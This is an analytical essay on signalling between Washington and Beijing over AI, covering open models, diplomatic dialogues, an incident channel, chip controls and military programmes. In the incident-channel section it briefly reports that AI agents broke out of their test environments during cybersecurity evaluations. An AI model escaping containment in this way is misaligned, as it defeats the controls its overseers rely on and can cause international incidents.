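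But a country that is behind gives up little by publishing. Suppose that 90 per cent of security seekers and 70 per cent of expansionists would let their companies publish models while the country trailed. Seeing a country allow this would raise trust from 0.5 to only 0.56. If 60 per cent of security seekers and 10 per cent of expansionists would still allow it once the country led, seeing it then would raise trust from 0.5 to 0.86. American analysts could therefore learn more from whether Beijing kept its companies' models open after China took the lead than from whether it allowed publication while China was behind.

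A government might also give AI models away to gain influence, much as it might build foreign ports. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di recommends using subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, with affordable open-source models for developing nations. President Xi has promoted China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Either type of state might seek influence this way.

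Chinese developers may be releasing open models purely out of commercial interest, since a free model attracts users whom a lesser-known company would otherwise struggle to win. American technology firms also signed a letter supporting open models that summer, though Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic was conspicuously absent. If companies in both countries favour openness for business reasons, Beijing may simply be tolerating what its developers want.

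Open releases may also suggest that a government is not very worried about catastrophe, because users can remove a published model's safeguards. CNAS analysts warn that governments lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, so a dangerous model could pass a badly designed test and spread worldwide. China's open releases could reasonably leave officials in Washington less suspicious that Beijing seeks dominance but more doubtful that it fears AI enough to join a slowdown.

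### Making a company's act count as the state's

A government can take responsibility for a company's restraint by endorsing it, making it a licence condition, or requiring it by law. Endorsement is the easiest. If the president publicly welcomed Anthropic's delay and asked other developers to match it, Beijing would have a reason to treat the delay as American policy. But the president could withdraw the request just as easily, and voters might not object.

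A law that covered every developer would be harder to reverse and would remove the problem of a competitor taking over. The legislation that Amodei proposed in November would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate on the AI Futures Project's model. If China did not slow down too, that delay of about four months would use up roughly two thirds of a six-month lead, or a third of a 12-month one.

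Gould and Bostock think this is too little to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. It would still be a far stronger signal than Anthropic's delay, because an expansionist with a six-month lead in the earlier example would lose its chance to dominate. The law would have to cover government projects as well, or an expansionist could move its work there.

The US government may not need new legislation to start slowing AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down, starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown, which a company could not do.

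Licensing would make a state responsible for the large training runs it approves as well as those it blocks, so a rival could fairly treat a dangerous run as the state's decision. Some officials may therefore prefer to leave the companies alone so they can deny that a race is their policy. That denial is already less convincing. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Foreign officials who saw this know that Washington can stop a company, and they may regard each model it allows as one it has approved.

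## Statements, dialogues and alert channels between Washington and Beijing since 2023

A presidential statement comes from the state, so a rival doesn't have to work out whom it represents. Since November 2023 the United States and China have signed a declaration on AI, supported each other's UN resolutions, made a pledge about nuclear weapons and agreed to tell each other about accidents. For each of these moves, a rival can ask whether the sender gave anything up by making it or would face a penalty for going back on it, whether the other side could check that the sender kept its word, and whether an expansionist state would have refused to make it.

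The last test matters most, because rivals learn nothing about a government's aims from a move that an expansionist would also willingly make, however large the sacrifice. Checking matters because an insincere government can promise a large sacrifice and then quietly not make it.

| Date | Move | Did it cost anything? | Could the rival check it? | Would an expansionist have refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
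| November 2023 | Both sign the Bletchley Declaration | Almost nothing | No, it sets no specific duty | No |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI | Almost nothing | Yes | No |
| March and July 2024 | Each supports the other's UN resolution | Nothing | Hardly | No |
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Some officials' time | Yes | No |
| November 2024 | Pledge of human control over nuclear use | Very little | No | Very unlikely |
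| July 2025 | Rival national plans | Little | Partly | No |
| October 2025 | China raises AI in South Korea | Nothing | There was no promise to check | No |
| May 2026 | Agreement in Beijing to open talks | Almost nothing | Yes | No |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Little to set up, more with each honest report | Partly | No, but it might withhold reports |
| November 2026 | Accord on humans in military decisions | Little, unless it covers every decision | No | Not on a narrow reading |

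A long list of such moves is weaker evidence than its length suggests. In the earlier example, joining an easy joint test raised trust from 0.5 to only 0.51. If each of the ten moves were an equally weak signal and independent of the others, together they would raise trust to 0.63. But a government that has decided to sound cooperative will make all ten, so the tenth adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

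### Declarations and first talks, 2023–24

On 1 November 2023, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration did not require any specific action. The next day, the United States and a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, backed state testing of new models before release.

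In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. It is easy to check whether a government keeps a promise to hold talks, but attendance is weak evidence of good intentions, because an expansionist state also has good reason to attend, if only to find out what its rival fears.

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second round. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting partly as ordinary diplomacy.

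The two countries cooperated more at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China among its co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, with American support. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI. The Chinese text calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that Beijing could use against American chip controls, but Washington could support the resolution without changing any of its rules.

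In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes the year of "grinding diplomacy" that preceded the agreement. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so it gave up nothing by agreeing. The agreement was a slightly larger step for China, which had been reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces at all.

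The pledge gives neither country any way to look inside the other's command system, and even an expansionist leader would want to keep the decision in human hands. But both governments published it in much the same words, which is an advantage over some later accords. In their CNAS commentary, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler want experts from both countries to work out what the pledge means in practice. That could make it easier to check, for instance by settling whether a human with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is really in control.

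### Rival plans and two summits, 2025–26

The second Trump administration initially showed less interest in statements about safety, even those that required no sacrifice. At an international summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States declined to. When signing requires no sacrifice, a refusal can be more informative than a signature, but this refusal could reflect either impatience with the wording or real indifference to the danger.

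In July 2025, the two governments published national AI plans within days of each other. The American plan, *Winning the Race*, aims for global technological dominance and proposes to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that set rules for AI. China's plan calls for international cooperation. Premier Li Qiang presented it in Shanghai together with a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

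The Chinese and American plans are much weaker evidence of intentions than they appear. China's sounds like the work of a security seeker and America's like that of an expansionist, but a security seeker afraid of falling behind would also want to win a race, and an expansionist could see a new organisation as a way to write rules that suit it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the suspicious view of the Chinese proposal in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that the organisation would rival the American and British safety institutes and let Beijing set the rules. They say an AI model largely wrote that passage.

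Xi raised AI as an area for cooperation when he met President Trump in South Korea in October 2025. According to CNAS, they did not discuss it in depth, and by May 2026 no further talks had taken place.

Trump then visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). A Chinese academic assessment from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were more cautious about the new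 channels.

The promised talks took place four months later. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September, and AI was among the subjects they discussed, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that they discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

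Placing AI under the trade talks puts it before officials who meet often, and He and Bessent can reach their presidents quickly. But a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the conversation about AI, and either side might offer cooperation on safety in exchange for a concession on something else. The other would then find it hard to tell whether the offer reflected concern about AI or a trade goal, such as selling more soybeans.

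### The Washington summit and its two readouts

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House then published its list of results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published China's in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The differences between their passages on AI are easy to see in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), where the news site ChinaTechNews quotes both.

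| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries have established it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

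The two governments' accounts are nearly identical in substance, which counts in the agreement's favour. Both told their own citizens that they had accepted the same two points, so neither could easily deny it later.

The difference in names is mostly a matter of taste. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese version never uses it. This could matter after an accident, because an official who took "SI incidents" literally might think the agreement didn't cover a chatbot failure or a faulty drone.

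Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would be serious enough to report or what a report would contain. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met.

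The Chinese list also includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Foreign minister Wang Yi added that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, while Xi urged safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In October, Wang went further and proposed that the two countries discuss rules that could apply worldwide (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

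### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to let the two countries exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also wanted it to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

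Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on both countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against safety risks and to keep AI always under human control. The readout does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, an incident channel or an agreement about military AI.

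American officials described more ambitious results, but they did so in interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two leaders as far apart on the subject.

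A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and then that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

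These are very different commitments. If a general ordered an attack and then released 500 drones that chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the narrow version because a human launched it, but each strike would violate the broad version unless someone had approved its target.

The narrow version requires a government to give up almost nothing, because even an expansionist government wants to decide for itself when to start a war. It also fits American conduct better than the broad version. The Pentagon had earlier penalised Anthropic for refusing to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons, and a government that had accepted the broad version would have had less reason to object to that refusal.

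The evidence for the agreement is also weaker than for the Lima pledge. It rests on a treasury secretary's statement, while the Chinese readout includes only Xi's general remark about human control. The omission is not a denial, since Beijing may have had other reasons for it. But the readout does not publicly commit China to the agreement, and China would lose little by interpreting it differently later. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

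It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November, as both governments had promised, and whether the incident channel can be used yet. In his speech, Bessent described both as plans. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards confirm that the meeting took place or that the channel is working. Officials may have met without announcing it. A missed date would be only a minor bad sign, since diplomats often miss dates.

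The leaders of the United States, China and Russia also jointly declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If that dialogue ever begins, experts could use it to work on the Lima pledge.

### What an incident channel could reveal

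An incident channel can be useful even between governments that assume the worst of each other, because its main purpose is to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. CNAS gives two examples of such accidents, an AI system attacking the wrong target in cyberspace and an autonomous ship colliding with another country's vessel. Accidents of this kind have already happened. According to CNAS, four leading American developers, including OpenAI, reported in the summer of 2026 that agents had broken out of their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations.

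Suppose Chinese engineers find an American AI agent inside a power company's network, and Beijing thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it got there by accident. Suppose Washington would use the channel to report a real accident 80 per cent of the time, and to disguise a deliberate attack as an accident 40 per cent of the time. A message would then raise Beijing's estimate to 82 per cent, and the absence of one would lower it to 44 per cent.

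Without a channel, Beijing would have stayed at 70 per cent. The channel therefore makes silence more alarming, which is a problem if a government is silent only because it doesn't know about an escape. Private companies run the most advanced models in the United States, so Washington can report an escape quickly only if the company has noticed it and told the authorities. A reporting agreement between governments works badly unless each also requires fast reporting at home.

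A record of accident reports could eventually provide some evidence of a government's motives. Reporting an accident can reveal a developer's abilities, its weak security or a project that the rival did not know about. An expansionist state with a secret programme has more to lose from this exposure, so it would report accidents at commercial companies and hide those at military laboratories. A government that admitted a serious failure in its own military AI would give stronger evidence of good faith than any of the statements so far.

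The rival could partly check such a record. If it independently discovers one incident in five, a government that hides ten has only an 11 per cent chance of keeping all ten hidden. But the two sides first have to agree on what counts as an incident, or they will argue about definitions each time a concealed case is discovered.

There is some reason to doubt China's compliance. CNAS, which favours talks, acknowledges that China has a poor record of keeping earlier bilateral commitments, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity.

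### Whether talking suits the side that is behind

Some American critics think talks with China about AI are worse than useless. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy in July 2026, argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it expects to cheat. American officials and courts would enforce a treaty at home, they say, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers ignored it. Their second reason is that China is behind in both advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up.

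They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations during the Cold War, and add that a dishonest party can learn about its rival's systems through inspections. They cite as recent evidence of bad faith an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, months after China's premier proposed his global AI organisation. In that campaign, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's own AI against about 30 targets.

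A trailing state's calls for restraint reveal little about its aims, because both a security seeker and an expansionist would like the leader to slow down. If 90 per cent of each type would ask for limits while behind, the request should not change how much the leader trusts the state making it. This applies to most of what Xi and Wang have said about human control and common rules.

The claim that limits would help China is less secure. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries stop training for six months. If both comply, the United States keeps its lead. China gains only if it trains in secret or keeps learning from American work during the pause, so the claim depends on how well each side could check the other.

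Dodge and Hochberg think that meaningful checks on an AI agreement are almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking tools instead. Their proposal somewhat weakens their case against inspection, because governments that can track chips closely enough to keep them out of China could use some of the same methods to monitor an agreement. If smugglers can easily defeat those methods, as their own examples suggest, export controls would also be less effective.

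Their criticism also applies more strongly to a treaty than to an incident channel. None of the steps taken since 2023 has required either country to train a smaller model or delay a release, and Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit. If Beijing hoped to slow the United States through talks, it has had little success so far.

Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and other commentators likewise attributed Washington's interest in the September talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. Some people in both countries therefore see the rival's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. A government that expects this reaction has a reason not to propose talks first, even if it wants them.

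### Whether talks can lead to costlier signals

Defenders of diplomacy mostly accept that talk alone proves little. Stokes and Remler argue that talks let each side deliver firm messages and explain how it would respond to particular acts, which can strengthen deterrence, and that the two countries might agree on norms over time. They consider military AI the most manageable subject because both countries want to avoid an unintended war. They also think the United States would look responsible if China walked out.

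Channels can also make possible acts that reveal more about a government's intentions. Before a rival could inspect a training run, the two sides would have to agree on who may visit and what they may take home. The 1988 joint American and Soviet experiment in monitoring nuclear tests likewise followed talks and visits to each other's test sites. A government can also use a private channel to tell its rival about a concession before announcing it publicly, as Bidgood and Revill recommend, so that the concession looks less like propaganda.

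Kelly and colleagues argue in their title for establishing a habit of talking before the first crisis. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an effort to build such a habit. He told the Associated Press that this could make stability less dependent on the two presidents, according to ABC News.

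The record only modestly supports this hope. The Geneva dialogue was supposed to be a beginning, but the two governments did not hold another on AI for 28 months. The later talks resulted more from meetings between Trump and Xi than from anything officials set up in 2024, so the dialogue may stop if those meetings do.

On the other hand, the subjects under discussion have become more specific. In 2023 the two governments agreed that AI might be dangerous, and by late 2026 they were planning to compare how they test models before release. Comparing methods reveals little, so even an expansionist government would do it, but it would prepare officials to exchange results for named models, which reveal much more. A government that shared an accurate test of its strongest system's ability to attack computer networks would be giving up valuable information, and the other side could ask to repeat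 the test.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. There they could make the September agreement easier to judge by publishing a shared definition of an incident, naming the offices that will send and receive reports, and announcing a date for a trial message. Each government could then see whether the other used the channel when it had something embarrassing to report, though these steps would not reveal either government's aims.

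## Chip controls, chip sales and military programmes as signals

While American and Chinese officials arranged dialogues that required almost no sacrifice, their governments made decisions about AI that required more. Washington gave up billions of dollars in chip sales, Beijing limited its own developers' access to chips they wanted, and both armed forces made AI a priority. Like any signal, these decisions are evidence of a government's aims only if an expansionist government would have decided differently.

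### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It said it wanted to keep the technology out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists broader goals: to impair Chinese AI and to prevent China from making its own high-end chips or developing its own advanced chipmaking equipment.

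Three weeks earlier, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had said that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Previously the country had aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead. Fear could explain the new aim as well as ambition could, because a frightened government would not know how small a lead was safe.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the 2022 rules with the H800, which complied with them. The rules of October 2023, whose stated aim was to close loopholes, blocked that chip too. They also covered more chipmaking equipment and extended the licence requirements for such equipment to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. *U.S. Technological Containment and the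 Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek still relied on the H800 for its V3 and R1 models.

American officials described their policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few sensitive technologies. At a forum in January 2024, a Chinese speaker named Zhao warned that it was becoming a big yard with an even higher fence, China Daily reported. The breadth of the controls is not a good test of motives, because AI chips have both military and civilian uses, and even a state that wanted only security would have to restrict a great deal of civilian industry. If the two uses were easy to separate, such a state would restrict only military technology, while an expansionist state would restrict as much as it could.

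The controls also made China's intentions harder to judge. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that they may have led Chinese owners to be more secretive about their largest machines, especially any that contained smuggled chips. American analysts could easily mistake that secrecy for a hidden attempt to gain dominance.

### Selling chips back

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules, on security grounds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the administration let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and said the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. Chinese regulators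 meanwhile summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it.

The H200, a more powerful chip, followed a similar course. After meeting President Xi in South Korea, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to review them case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters had to certify that American customers had enough supply, send the chips for testing in the United States and guard against unauthorised remote use. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the arrangement included a 25 per cent tariff and followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive.

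A concession like this would be reassuring if the United States had simply given up part of its lead. Suppose a Chinese official has trust of 0.5 and thinks that 40 per cent of security seekers and 10 per cent of expansionists would relax a control without getting anything in return. Seeing the United States do so would raise the official's trust to 0.8. But if relaxing the control also brought in magnets and tariff revenue, perhaps 80 per cent of security seekers and 70 per cent of expansionists would do it, and trust would rise only to 0.53.

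A trade concession is also weak reassurance because it may show only what Washington wants from trade, an example of the ambiguity about issues that Yoder describes. Even an expansionist state might sell second-best chips to keep Chinese developers dependent, and Lutnick's remark made that interpretation easy. The sale can also cast doubt on the original control. If Washington will exchange a chip for magnets, Chinese officials may conclude that it never considered the chip very dangerous and was using national security as a pretext.

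However, Washington cannot take back chips that Chinese companies already have. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. The repeated loosening of controls that Rendall and colleagues mention also counts against the most extreme view of American policy, that Washington would do anything to keep powerful AI out of Chinese hands. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that American critics of China saw the H200 approvals as a sign of confusion and accused the administration of having no coherent line between commercial competition and military containment.

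### The rule on overseas data centres

In November 2026 the United States tightened its export controls again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries and using them remotely. The Commerce Department's export control bureau said its new rule would stop them from using remote access to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments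 to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, on the grounds that chips could be diverted to China, with an exception for many American-owned companies.

China's foreign ministry called the rule coercion and said the United States was suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry had made a similar complaint in June, after the United States issued guidance that licence requirements applied to Chinese-owned companies wherever they were.

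If Washington is right that advanced chips in Chinese hands endanger the United States, it has good reason to control rented chips too, since a model trained in Malaysia is just as powerful as one trained in Shanghai. Both types of state would therefore want such a rule. The threshold of about 760 chips is somewhat more revealing, because developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips and so low a limit also catches ordinary commercial customers. A security seeker worried only about frontier models could have set it higher. It would not have needed a low limit to stop customers dividing their work among several sites, because the rule already counts linked data centres together. The low threshold is slight evidence that Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI in general, though a cautious security seeker might want that too.

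Beijing cannot easily dismiss the rule as the work of one agency, because BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the people offering to cooperate on safety were also restricting China's access to chips. They could also suspect that Bessent wanted something to bargain with, in which case a later relaxation would reassure them no more than the H20's return did.

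### Rare earths and the chips China did not buy

China can also apply pressure, because it refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many other products. In April 2025, days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, are critical for magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

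In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its controls and extended the rules to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long claimed similar reach over chips. Chinese officials would also review case by case any export meant for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. Beijing said the controls protected national security and served non-proliferation. After the summit in South Korea, it suspended the October measures for a year, and it has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing requirements remain in force.

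China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch knowledge network on China, sees China's export controls mainly as a means of deterrence and coercion in economic warfare, in response to American use of the same methods. The timing fits retaliation, since the October measures came ten days after Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. But controls that deter American pressure could also support a Chinese demand about something else, such as Taiwan. American officials would learn more about Beijing's aims from its demands than from the existence of the controls.

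The suspension is a weak signal for the same reason as the chip sales: Beijing got something in return and can end the suspension within weeks. An expansionist would pause a threat that had already worked, and a security seeker would want to keep the threat available while American controls remained.

China's reluctance to buy American chips is more surprising, because it slows Chinese developers. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import* (2026). Officials had earlier told companies they could buy a limited number, reportedly fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, but should favour Chinese chips for running them. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times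 its price a year before. Later in November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason.

A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two, and was determined to build it first, would probably have bought every H200 it could. Beijing's refusal of the chips is therefore decent evidence that it is not in that kind of hurry. It is weaker evidence of peaceful aims, because a security seeker and an expansionist preparing for a long contest would both want chips that Washington could not cut off.

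Analysts disagree about whether American controls caused this drive for self-reliance. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that Xi's policy predates the controls and is not a response to them. A paper on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university institute, argues that the sanctions gave China's chip industry an important boost, because even Huawei had preferred to buy the best chips from foreign suppliers. Both can be right, since Beijing may have wanted self-reliance all along but Chinese chipmakers may have lacked willing customers until the controls restricted foreign supply. An early start would not show that the policy is offensive, because a government that feared an embargo would also begin before one was imposed.

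### Visible military programmes

On 9 January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy. According to The Cipher Brief, the strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly, but matching funding did not follow. Without that funding, the strategy is closer to a statement than to a costly signal.

Outsiders learn about China's military ambitions mainly through publications. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in journals and newspapers linked to China's armed forces. Many of the articles discuss how AI could speed up kill chains, the steps from finding a target to striking it. The armed forces' most ambitious goal is to match or exceed American capabilities by mid-century. A professor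 at a Chinese military university wrote of creating "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

That phrase resembles Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead, and each side could quote the other's words as proof of a bid for dominance. Sullivan's words are stronger evidence of policy, because he was stating the government's position and the professor was not. But neither quotation proves that a side seeks dominance, because a weaker military that wants only to be safe would still try to catch up.

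The military programmes show more about how much each side worries about catastrophe. Wang and colleagues found that Chinese military authors wrote about scarce data, commanders' poor understanding of AI and new vulnerabilities to hacking, but paid little attention to uncontrolled AI or escalation. In his strategy, Hegseth similarly accepts imperfection for the sake of speed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that published articles may not reflect what officers discuss privately. Still, this gives analysts on either side little reason to think that the other's armed forces would slow down because of the danger.

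### Defensive and offensive readings

Supporters and critics of these policies mostly agree about what each government did. They disagree about why.

| Act | Defensive reading | Offensive reading |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | They keep American technology out of a rival's military (FDD and US officials) | They suppress China's high-tech industries (China's foreign and commerce ministries) |
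| Chinese rare-earth controls | They deter American economic pressure (one purpose that China Kennisnetwerk identifies) | They coerce other countries (another purpose it identifies) |
| Chinese investment in AI | It protects China from being cut off (Chinese officials) | It aims to displace the United States as AI leader by 2030 (US intelligence agencies) |
| American military AI | It answers the most capable competitor (US officials) | It seeks absolute military advantage (a long-standing Chinese criticism of major powers) |

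Each government thus describes its own acts as defensive and its rival's as offensive. The security dilemma predicts this when both states seek only security, but an expansionist state would also call its own acts defensive.

The scholar Sun Chenghao says that some in China read the latest US National Security Strategy as narrowing competition to economic and technological power and a few flashpoints (China Focus' *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*). That reading might reassure them about American aims in other areas, but the two countries would still compete over AI.

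The best theoretical case for reading chip controls as defensive is the formal argument for limited containment in Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets*. By its logic, a security-seeking United States might restrict China's access to chips partly to learn what China wants. But containment has to be unconditional to reveal this, and Washington has instead tightened and loosened its controls during trade negotiations. Even an expansionist China therefore has a reason to act agreeably while the bargaining lasts.

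Bessent said in May that the United States and China could have good discussions about AI "because we are in the lead". A security seeker might well feel safe enough to talk only while ahead. But if the United States will talk only while it is ahead, talks require China to accept the vulnerability it fears.

A security-seeking government would be more likely than an expansionist one to lift a control if the danger that supposedly justified it went away. Suppose China let inspectors confirm that its largest data centres were not training military models, and asked Washington to end its chip controls in return. If 50 per cent of security-seeking American governments and 10 per cent of expansionist ones would agree, agreement would raise Beijing's trust from 0.5 to 0.83, and refusal would lower it to 0.36. Washington could similarly test Beijing by offering a dependable supply of chips and asking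 it to end its rare-earth licences. Neither government has made such an offer, so each can still explain its controls by pointing to the other's.
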